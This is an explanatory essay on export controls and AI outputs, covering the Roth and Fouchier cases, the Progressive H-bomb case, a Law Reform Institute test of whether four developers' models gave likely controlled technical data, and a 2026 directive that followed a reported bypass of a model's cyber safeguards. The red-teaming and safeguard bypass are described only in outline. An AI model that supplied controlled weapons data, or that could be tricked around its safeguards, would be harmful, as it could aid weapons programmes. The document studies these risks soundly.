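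File format is also an imperfect guide to danger. A rule that restricts only machine-readable files would allow detailed written instructions for finishing a receiver with a hand drill, which could be more useful than G-code to someone who owns a drill but no milling machine. A developer worried about homemade guns would need to cover both written instructions and machine-readable files.

A request for G-code is not suspicious in itself, because machinists ask for it every day to make ordinary parts such as water pump impellers. The Commerce Department's clause accounts for this by specifying the object as well as the format. It covers a file only if the file is ready for a machine that can use it to make a firearm, frame or receiver.

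## University research: the Roth prosecution and the H5N1 licence dispute

The exclusions for public information do little for unpublished research. A professor who showed a foreign student last week's measurements could need a licence, even if the two planned to publish them in a journal. The exclusions for fundamental research address this by freeing many results from control as soon as a laboratory obtains them.

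### The 1985 directive

In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of whether scientific information needed controls. It found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication. President Reagan then set out his policy in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189.

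The directive defined fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguished this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies and governments ordinarily restrict. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded university research, the agency paying for it was to classify it. The agency had to consider classification before awarding a grant, so a scientist would usually know from the start whether the work was secret.

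The directive's last sentence allowed other restrictions if a statute provided for them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The export control laws are statutes, and they can put unclassified research off limits to foreigners.

### How researchers lose the exclusion

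The current EAR rule is BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Such technology is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on the research "for proprietary or national security reasons".

The ITAR clause, which Oklahoma State University quotes for its staff, also covers basic and applied research. A university loses the exclusion if it or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the US government funds the work and specific controls on access to the results apply. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, warns its scientists that accepting limits on the citizenship of team members is enough to lose the exclusion.

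Under the EAR, some reviews before publication do not make research subject to control. A sponsor may check a manuscript for its own proprietary information, and a university may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. A general reminder in a contract that export laws exist does not count as a specific control. A government right to withhold permission to publish does count, but only until it expires. A graph can therefore become uncontrolled when the restriction ends, even though it is just as useful to a weapons designer as before.

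The EAR exclusion covers what the research produces but not controlled information that someone supplies for it. Suppose a company lends a university the unpublished production drawings of a listed infrared camera, and the researchers use them to study how dust affects its lens. They can show a foreign student their graph of the results without a licence but may need one to show her the drawings. If a user uploaded a folder containing both, a model that treated everything in it as university research would be wrong about the drawings.

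### Roth and the drone contract

John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, studied plasma, the ionized gas found in lightning and fluorescent lamps. He shared a patent on the plasma actuator, an electrical device that controls how air flows over a wing. The Air Force hoped to use actuators on drones in place of heavier mechanical flaps. In April 2005 it awarded a $749,751 contract to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company that Roth's former student Daniel Sherman had helped found. The company gave Roth and the university a subcontract worth $73,000 a year, according to *Why the Professor Went to Prison* (Golden, 2012).

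The contract barred foreign nationals from the project, and Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied. He still proposed two graduate students for the work, an American named Truman Bonds and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. Sherman objected to Dai, so they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. That arrangement lasted about two months, and by July 2005 Bonds was emailing Dai his weekly reports.

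The US Attorney's Office's *Government's Trial Brief* shows that much of the evidence was routine laboratory material. The weekly reports recorded tests of particular actuator designs. Six of them supported a count each, and two quarterly reports supported two more. The company had also built the Force Stand, an instrument to measure the forces an actuator produced. Prosecutors charged Roth with exporting a defense service because Dai used the stand in the university laboratory. They brought another count over a laboratory tour in which an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, learned how it worked.

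In May 2006 Roth asked the university to let Nourgostar take over from Dai. The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, told him that the project was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming lecture trip to China. Roth flew there with a printed weekly report, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop holding a proposal to another defence agency. The proposal included controlled information from Boeing. While he was away, he had Dai email him a draft conference paper through a Chinese professor's account. The draft contained data and diagrams from Dai's reports. Customs officers searched Roth on his return and found that he had been carrying a copy of Witherspoon's warning.

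None of the material was classified, according to The Daily Beast's *Air Force Scientist Spilled No Secrets. He Still Went to Prison*. A former associate of Roth's blamed the contract and told the site that "even a blank sheet of paper from that research was export-controlled". He exaggerated, since prosecutors had to show that each item was a defense article, but he was right that the contract was important.

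Roth had told Witherspoon that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. At the trial his lawyer said Roth had never stopped believing that the arms export law did not apply, according to Export Law Blog's *Opening Statements Given in Roth Trial* (2008). Roth also maintained that the fundamental research exclusion covered him. He had some grounds for thinking the technology was public, since researchers in at least half a dozen countries were studying actuators and Russians had put one on a glider. But new measurements do not become public because the device is well known. The contract also contained restrictions of the kind that end the exclusion, and an intention to publish could not restore it. Roth did consider submitting the conference paper, but the dean of engineering told him he needed the university's approval, which he never received.

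In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen unlicensed exports and one count of wire fraud. The fraud count rested on the theory that he had deprived the university of his honest services. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Air Force OSI's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* describes the case as the first conviction for a deemed export. Roth began his sentence in 2012, after exhausting his appeals, and left prison in February 2015. Sherman pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received 14 months. Prosecutors did not charge the university, which had reported the violations itself.

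The Sixth Circuit rejected Roth's appeal in *United States v. Roth* (2011). He argued that the data were unrelated to a listed article because the next tests would have used a commercial aircraft. The court answered that the project's final aim was a military drone and that the definition of technical data covers design and development as well as production. A researcher therefore cannot treat the early stages of a weapons project as civilian.

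Roth also argued that the government should have had to prove he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The court held that a wilful violation requires only knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. The trial judge had told the jurors that exporting the data in the good-faith belief that it was legal would not be wilful. Roth had been warned many times, and the jurors evidently did not accept that he believed the exports were legal.

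The judges reasoned that this standard was fair because only educated people with unusual access to military data can export such data, so the law is unlikely to trap an innocent person. This reasoning is less reassuring if a model can produce technical data for a user who has never worked near a defence project and has had no warnings.

### Fouchier and the export licence

The European rules also exempt some research, but on a different basis. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because their respiratory systems resemble those of humans. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but they had caught it from birds, not from one another.

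The US National Institutes of Health had funded the research, and Fouchier wanted to publish it in the American journal *Science*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, unanimously recommended against publication unless the authors removed some details of their methods. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The board changed its mind in March after seeing a revised manuscript, although a third of its members still objected (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*).

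By then the paper also faced export controls. The EU's 2009 dual-use regulation listed highly pathogenic H5 viruses and the technology for producing them. In March 2012 the Dutch government told parliament that anyone transferring detailed information about the virus outside the EU needed an export licence. No European government had required one for a scientific manuscript before.

The regulation exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defined as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim" (quoted in Newscana's *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science*, 2013). A Dutch official said a detailed analysis of the legislation had convinced the government that this exemption did not apply, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Fouchier replied that he would never apply for a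 licence because doing so would set a precedent.

He gave way and applied for an export licence on 24 April 2012, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without one. The government granted the licence three days later, and the paper appeared in June. In a letter to parliament that September, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Dutch ministers acknowledged that they had no policy for handling dual-use research at any stage from proposal to publication.

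Erasmus sued, arguing that the work was basic research because the team wanted to understand how the virus could spread between mammals, and that its methods were already well known. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the judges regarded making H5N1 airborne as "a practical goal". They added that courts should read exceptions to the controls strictly and that scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

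The court's reasoning about goals is hard to apply because nearly every experiment has a practical goal, in the sense that someone is trying to make something happen. A physicist who cools a gas to study it has the goal of cooling it. If that were enough to disqualify the research, the exemption would cover little besides theory.

The government had better evidence in Fouchier's own account of his aims, in which he described the study as basic science that also had practical benefits for surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* also quotes him as having decided "to make a virus that is transmissible" because respected virologists had thought it impossible. That sounds more like curiosity about nature than product development. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on Dutch biosecurity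 policy, found Fouchier's explanations inconsistent and wondered whether fundamental research still existed in the life sciences, since researchers now think about applications from the start. His remarks appear in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling on procedural grounds. Erasmus had applied for the licence and received it, so the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government was entitled to require a licence. The government still considered its approach vindicated. Van der Bruggen thought researchers should continue to apply for licences, and that anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement should go to court before applying.

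### Openness or distance from use

The American exclusion depends on whether researchers can share their results, so it can cover work with an obvious application. The European exemption depends on the purpose of the work, even if the researchers want to publish everything. A project can therefore qualify for one and not the other. The third project in the table is invented.

| Research | American test | European test |
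|---|---|---|
| Roth's measurements of actuators | Fails, because the contract restricted access | Probably fails, because the aim was to steer a drone |
| Fouchier's airborne H5N1 | Probably passes, because the team intended to publish and was free to do so | Failed in the 2013 ruling, which no longer stands |
| A theory of turbulence in plasma, under a contract that lets the sponsor block publication | Fails | Probably passes |

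The American test is easier for a university to administer because an export control officer can read a contract and see whether it limits publication or foreign participation. Witherspoon identified the problem with Roth's project within days of hearing about it. The Dutch authorities had to interpret the purpose of an experiment that was already finished, and the scientist who had done it disagreed with them.

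Neither test matters unless the controls cover the subject. Fouchier pointed out that the Haarlem ruling would not affect his planned research on H7N9, another bird flu virus, because the EU list did not include it. H7N9 had killed 43 people in China that year. A model that followed the list exactly would have treated two very similar experiments differently.

### What a model can tell from a paper

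A model can often recognise a published paper from its layout, the journal's name or a search. It then has little need for the fundamental-research test, because the exclusions for public information usually apply. The test matters most for drafts, unfinished theses and laboratory notes. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* explains that whether such work qualifies depends on sponsors' restrictions and government controls. A user who uploads a figure from this work is unlikely to include the research contract.

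A model could have badly misjudged Roth's conference paper. It would have had good reason to think the paper was ordinary university research, because a professor and his graduate student had written it and its diagrams showed a device that other scientists were discussing openly. Asking the user might not have helped, since Roth would probably have sincerely answered that the subject was public. The proposal on his laptop was easier to judge because all but one of its pages carried an export control warning.

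A model has more evidence for applying the European test, because scientists usually explain their purpose in a paper's introduction. But they also write introductions to persuade editors and funders that the work is useful. A model that relied on introductions would be stricter with researchers who mentioned a vaccine than with those who described the same experiment as a study of evolution. Users could also get around the test by asking about a principle when they wanted a method. And the test would be a poor general rule for diagrams, since almost everyone who uploads a drawing of a water pump has a practical aim.

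Neither exclusion fits the model's own contribution well. A missing value that a model fills in for one user in a private conversation is not necessarily a research result that anyone intends to publish. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) add in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that a model trained only on public data can still produce combinations that count as new controlled information.

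### When open research is more dangerous

A stronger reason not to copy the American test is that it does not measure danger. Roth's data could help an engineer already designing a drone with plasma actuators but were of little use to most other people. Fouchier's paper described how to make a deadly virus more contagious, yet the American test would probably have left it uncontrolled.

Other open research has raised the same concern. In 2002 American scientists reported in *Science* that they had made live poliovirus from genetic material ordered over the internet. In 2005 *Science* and *Nature* published studies of the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed about 50 million people. Critics feared that terrorists could use the information to recreate the virus. The biosecurity board supported publication, and the editor of *Science* argued that the research could help prevent another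 pandemic.

Fouchier made a similar case for his own paper. He argued that countries with outbreaks could respond aggressively to the mutations in the field if they knew which ones to look for. He also thought that terrorists had much easier options than modifying H5N1. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, all the mutations already existed in natural bird flu strains, though not together in one strain. These are serious arguments for publication, but they do not show that a model should help someone repeat the experiment, because the model could supply skill the person lacks, as with the rifle receiver.

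For most engineering, open publication is still a useful sign that an answer will add little risk. A developer should give publication much less weight for the few subjects in which a small group could cause a very large number of deaths. The biosecurity board's first recommendation suggests how a model could respond without refusing the whole subject. The model could explain what the researchers found and why it matters for public health, but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work.

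Such a rule would also withhold details from scientists with a good reason to want them. In Fouchier's case, the government could only allow full publication or forbid it. As a compromise, Enemark would let governments license researchers to send sensitive findings to selected recipients. A developer could likewise give fuller answers to laboratories it had vetted.

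## Secrets assembled from public sources: the Progressive magazine case

The exclusions for published information and fundamental research apply to particular items, such as a file on a website or a graph from a laboratory. They are harder to apply when someone combines many public items to work out something that none of them contains. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that had been put together this way.

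### A manuscript sent for checking

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, prepared the article and its diagrams for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He said he had used only open sources and interviews. Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that he spoke to scientists and Department of Energy employees.

On 27 February the magazine's managing editor sent the department a copy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials answered that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages so the article could still appear. The magazine replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day.

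Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily blocked publication of the disputed passages on 9 March. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted until the end of the case.

The government accepted that some of Morland's information was public. It argued, as Warren recounted in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), that officials could still classify public information if someone compiled it and the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. On this view, a court should compare the practical effect of the new article with that of earlier disclosures, not ask whether each fact had appeared before. The government also claimed that nobody had ever published the core of the article. The physicist Hans Bethe supported this claim in an affidavit, saying he did not believe that scientists outside the government's weapons programmes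 knew the concepts Morland described.

The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the same information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. It argued that the government was asking for peacetime censorship based on conjecture. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, thought the article would benefit the country by showing that secrecy did not keep it safe.

### Warren's reasons

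Warren read the affidavits and concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to separate relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and make correct guesses. Warren compared him with the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine, which few of its readers could have done.

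Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists. He worried that a medium-sized country with both could use the article to avoid blind alleys. To show how long a basic mistake can last, he described a French team in the late 1930s that had overlooked an elementary feature of the nuclear chain reaction. No other physicist noticed the error for about a year.

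Mark and Scher cite a similar case from 1940, when American scientists withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

The magazine relied on the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found that case different because the history described events at least three years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had prohibited publication. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

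In the end the judge compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

This comparison gives little indication of how likely either outcome was, and Warren's own estimate varied. He wrote in his opinion that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster, but in his formal findings that publication "will result in" immediate damage. The difference matters because a test from the Pentagon Papers case requires that publication "will surely" cause such damage. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the United States first exploded one, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to get. But few countries had the necessary industry, which could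 also explain the small number. A developer who considered only the worst possible outcome could justify having a model refuse almost any question about nuclear physics.

### The end of the case

Warren first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists, but they did not reach an agreement. He expected the case to go to the Supreme Court.

While the case was on appeal, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its suit. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. *The Progressive* then published Morland's article. Christianson, in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, judges that the article gave little more than a general description and lacked the many details needed to design a weapon. Its publication could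 not show whether Warren had been right, because a government that learned something from it would have had no reason to say so.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The government had sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act defines Restricted Data as "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that officials have declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

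Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call it "born secret". Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate. In 1976 he designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work.

The act also reaches further than export rules, because the recipient need not be foreign. It forbids disclosing Restricted Data to "any person" if the discloser has reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. An American magazine could therefore break the law by publishing such data, even if all its readers were American.

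The department's regulations leave more room for judgement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumptively secret until the department's director of classification decides. The director must consider whether the information would help another country or a terrorist, whether publishing it would benefit public discussion, and whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify it. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing.

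A leak does not automatically declassify information. People with access to Restricted Data must not comment on the accuracy of what they see in the open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the publication itself. The government ran a similar risk by suing *The Progressive*, because readers could infer from the lawsuit that Morland had probably got something right.

### Civil nuclear technology

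A separate set of rules, Part 810, covers American help with foreign nuclear energy, including reactors, fuel, uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. An American company can send commercial reactor designs to France without advance approval, though it must report the transfer. France is one of 51 destinations on the approved list, which Thailand joined in April 2026, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). Enrichment and reprocessing technology needs specific approval for every destination.

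Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* discusses a company that wants to give a foreign customer seminars based on documents in a public government database. The company can share the documents freely, but it may need approval to share any interpretation or analysis of its own that is not public too.

This resembles the State Department's view of the engineer who explains an encyclopedia article, except that under Part 810 the outcome depends on whether the analysis itself is public. A model that quotes a reactor manual from the database is repeating public information, but if it uses the manual to work out an unpublished operating limit for a user's reactor, that limit may not be public information.

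| | Arms and dual-use rules | Restricted Data | Part 810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An item, usually on a list | A nuclear subject | A nuclear activity |
| Recipient | Foreign persons | Anyone | Foreign persons |
| Effect of publication | Usually ends the control on that information | Does not automatically end secrecy | Frees the published information, but not necessarily a new analysis of it |

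### How public facts can add up to a secret

The regulations on Restricted Data recognise two ways in which unclassified information can become classified. In "association", two or more facts combined in a specific way make a classified statement. In "compilation", the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large number of often similar items adds enough value to justify secrecy.

An example from outside the nuclear field shows the difference between association and compilation. Suppose a museum's newsletter announces that its most valuable painting will go on loan on 3 May, a haulier's website shows the van it uses for the museum, and a city notice gives the hour when the street outside will close. Putting these facts together is association, and a thief can learn from all three when and where to find the painting in a van. Listing the alarm system at every museum in the country, using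 the suppliers' own websites, is compilation. Each entry is harmless enough, but the complete list lets a thief choose the easiest target.

For ordinary classified information, an executive order has allowed officials to classify a compilation only if it reveals a relationship that the separate items do not and that relationship itself meets the standards for secrecy. In 2008 the US Navy told its classifiers to consider this rule because of the large volume of data on its networks and websites, according to FAS.

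Officials may mark the secret paragraphs in some documents, but never in a document that is secret by compilation. No single paragraph in such a document has to be secret on its own, so deleting one would not necessarily remove the secret. A filter that checks a model's answer sentence by sentence could miss this kind of secret for the same reason.

The obvious reply is that the pieces of information remain available to anyone able to put them together. Morland had no access to the weapons programme, and the *Press Connection* letter suggests that others could get as far as he had. The reply is especially strong for the hydrogen bomb, because a country with enough scientists to build one also has scientists who can read the open literature, and so would have had the least need for the article.

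But they would still have to decide which parts to believe. Warren found that public sources suggested several possible designs, and that none correctly described the type the United States used. A reader with several plausible answers may need years to eliminate the wrong ones, and an accurate synthesis can save that time even if it contains no new measurements. The Intelsat reviewers gave the same kind of help when they told Chinese engineers which explanation to doubt. The reply is also weaker for weapons that take less industry to build than a hydrogen bomb, since someone may have the materials and equipment but not the skill to combine the public information.

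### Restricted Data and AI models

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be Restricted Data even if the model drew only on public sources. The format would not matter, because the definition covers "all data", which includes diagrams as well as text. They see "a high chance" that the law would hold a model liable for such an answer, though in practice the government would have to pursue the developer or the user.

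That estimate seems too confident. Zhang and Henderson describe Morland's information as publicly available, but Warren found that some of his concepts were not. The ruling therefore does not establish that combining only public facts can produce Restricted Data. According to Mark and Scher, it is also the only ruling that directly addresses information born secret, and it does not bind other courts. They add that prosecutions over leaked Restricted Data are rare. One reason may be that a public trial can reveal more secrets.

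The government would also have to show that the developer had reason to believe the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think Warren assumed this once he had found the article dangerous. They suggest that a court could do the same with a developer, particularly one that has published warnings about its models' nuclear risks. But Department of Energy officials had told *The Progressive*, by telephone and in person, that publication would help other countries. A developer that has received no such warning about a particular answer is in a better position than the magazine was.

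Zhang and Henderson suggest that if people could extract nuclear secrets from a model whose weights anyone can download, the weights themselves might be born secret. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's outputs, so perhaps only those outputs would be born secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure for testing models, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also question whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct secrets, and suggest focusing on later steps towards a weapon.

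The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), the federal office that oversees government secrecy, prohibits officials from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other unapproved networks. Its notice does not cover what to do if a system assembles a secret from unclassified files.

### Judging the assembled answer

A model with a search tool could find a public source for every sentence of an answer and still give the user something no public source contains. Morland's readers would have benefited from his ability to select and guess, and a model offers a similar ability to anyone who asks. It could also calculate an unpublished figure from a published photograph, as Taylor did. Checking that each fact is public therefore does not show that the whole answer is harmless.

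A developer could instead compare the complete answer with the best single public source. Warren did something like this when he found Morland's article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature. An answer would add little if it only matched a well-known encyclopedia entry, but much more if it resolved contradictions between sources, filled the gaps and put everything in working order.

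Applied to every subject, this comparison would make a model useless, because most good answers combine sources. Someone repairing a water pump may want a model to reconcile three manuals and a parts diagram because no single page does so. The comparison makes sense only for a few subjects in which the worst outcome is catastrophic. The Atomic Energy Act is similarly limited in subject, and even there the department presumes that basic science and general information about the effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified. A student can learn why the government sued *The Progressive*, and why Warren ruled as he did, without learning anything about the bomb's design.

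Within those subjects, a developer should also consider requests to check a drawing. Suppose a user uploads four sketches of a nuclear weapon, all copied from public websites, and asks which is right. A one-word answer would contain no technical detail, but it could save the user from pursuing three wrong designs. The model would have to decline to assess any of the sketches, because if it criticised the wrong ones and refused to discuss the right one, the refusal would reveal the answer.

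## Model outputs as exports: a test of four developers' models and the June 2026 directive

An American engineer who explains a missile part to a foreign colleague may need a licence. The Law Reform Institute, which works on AI policy and export controls, tested whether a chatbot's explanation could need one too. It asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of the Munitions List. An expert who had previously analysed classification requests for DDTC helped judge whether the answers would probably qualify as technical data. The Institute reported in Just Security in December 2025 that every model gave answers that would probably qualify in at least one category.

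The Institute calls the test a proof of concept, not a benchmark. Its account gives no success rates, so the result could reflect a few lucky answers or many consistent ones. The Institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get around the ITAR, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the answers concerned something like a door bracket or something like a guidance system.

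Nobody tested the answers by building anything from them, and their correctness matters legally as well as practically. If a model invented a 90 mm hole spacing for the F-35 bracket, its answer would look like technical data but fit no aircraft. There is less doubt about a general design method because it can work without matching any existing part.

The test may also have understated what the models could do. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to trick the models into answering, which a determined adversary would do. Developers have since replaced those models with much more capable ones.

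### Who exports an answer

The Institute's legal argument begins with the definitions of technical data and technology. Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information, so a missile schematic falls under the ITAR whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. Either version could cause harm if a foreign army used it.

Somebody must also have exported the information. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. The ITAR don't define the word but use it for whoever controls an export and has to get it authorized. The Institute reasons that a user in China can't be the exporter of an answer, because he receives it, which leaves the company that developed the model and gave him access. The company chooses the safeguards and decides who may log in.

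The weak point in this argument is that an AI company has less control over what it sends than an aircraft maker, which picks a part and ships it. The AI company may never learn what its model told a particular user. The Institute answers that the company still has some control, and that civil penalties apply even to unintended exports. The company would not automatically escape liability if a user tricked the model into answering.

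The FedEx case partly supports the Institute, since BIS penalized FedEx for shipments that its screening software had missed. But FedEx had a recipient's name and address to check. An AI company often has no reliable name for the user, and no description of the item until the model has written it.

The Institute limits its argument to companies that both develop and run their models. If an engineering software firm rents a model from a developer and builds a drawing assistant on it, the firm knows its customers, the developer controls the model's training, and each could plausibly call the other the exporter. Models that anyone can download raise a further problem. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

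If an American in Ohio asks the question, the company exports nothing by answering. She becomes the exporter if she forwards the answer to a supplier in Taiwan, as Honeywell did with its drawings.

### Public sources and private answers

Developers could reply that the exclusions for public information should cover the answers because their models learned mostly from public web pages. The Institute accepts that many answers will qualify, but it gives three reasons why others may not. A model can combine scattered facts into something new, as Morland did. A fact from an open website may not be in the public domain under the ITAR. And answering one person's prompt does not publish the information.

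The Institute's point about private replies refutes only the claim that whatever a public chatbot will tell anyone who asks is public for that reason. A published fact stays published when a model repeats it to one user. The Institute's case therefore rests mainly on answers that go beyond their sources and on facts that were never properly published. The account of the test doesn't give the number of answers of either kind.

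### Three bad options for developers

The Institute sees three options for developers and considers all of them unworkable. A developer could try to classify every answer before the user receives it. A human expert may need hours to do this for one piece of information, and the result also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A Canadian in Canada may need no licence for information that would require one for a South African in the United States, while a transfer to a Russian in Russia may be prohibited.

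Alternatively, the developer could have its model refuse everything close to a controlled subject. The ITAR and EAR cover so much of aerospace, manufacturing and computing that the model would be of little use to many engineers and students. Foreign users could switch to models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which do not face comparable restrictions. The developer's remaining option is to risk penalties by releasing the model without such controls.

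Developers already work somewhere between these extremes, refusing some requests and accepting some mistakes. The Institute essentially wants the government to approve this kind of middle course. Officials would concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, expect less of developers for ordinary dual-use items, and not demand filters that never fail. They would also consider whether foreign models could produce the same information. The EAR already let BIS relax controls on goods that buyers can get abroad, but only one item at a time.

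The law would come closer to measuring uplift if it took foreign models into account, because a refusal by a model in California does little good if a model in Beijing gives the same answer. But if every developer could excuse an answer by pointing to a competitor's model, the least careful company in the world would set the standard for all of them. Officials would need to check that the foreign model's answer was as accurate and as easy to get.

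### Biological testing by foreign experts

Export rules can also hinder the tests developers use to decide what a model should refuse. Before release, developers and outside specialists check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. They question it about pathogens, hold long conversations with it about weapon design, and have it engineer harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Their prompts and reports can contain controlled information, and many of the best specialists are from Canada, Britain or EU countries.

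If a tester in Washington emails her results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, she may have made a deemed export to the United Kingdom. Bloomfield and colleagues report that authorization can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their evaluations within weeks. A developer may then have to delay the release, use only American testers, or risk breaking the law.

The problem is less severe under the EAR than this suggests. Certain biological technologies can be exported without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which aims to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons and includes most Western allies. The ITAR exempt some exports to Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not those involving biological agents. A Canadian tester may therefore be free to discuss a model's answers about producing ricin, but need State Department approval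 to discuss its answers about weaponizing anthrax. Both agencies can also authorize several years of exchanges with named people, so a developer that plans ahead does not have to apply again for each model.

American testers also worry about section 744.6, the rule against knowingly supporting biological weapons programmes. A researcher who gets a model to describe steps towards a weapon, to show that it can, might fear she has broken the rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think she has not, because testing a model is very different from developing a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm it.

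Bloomfield and colleagues propose faster licence reviews with guaranteed response times and narrow exemptions under both sets of rules. Approved organisations could work with screened specialists from low-risk countries if they kept records and accepted audits. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a broader, general authorization covering tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep some controls, because a company that might be liable for its model's answers has a good reason to find out what those answers are.

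The same issue arises when a developer's foreign employees use unreleased models, which may have fewer safeguards than the public versions. The Law Reform Institute recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Such a plan would include personnel screening, restricted access, training and logs of how staff use the model. Six months after the Institute's commentary appeared, the Commerce Department imposed a much blunter control on both foreign employees and customers.

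### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an export control directive, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

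The directive was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to require a single company to get a licence without first making a general rule. Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing a way around some of Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. But the directive covered all use of the models, including harmless requests such as a plumber in Madrid asking Fable about a water pump.

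Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

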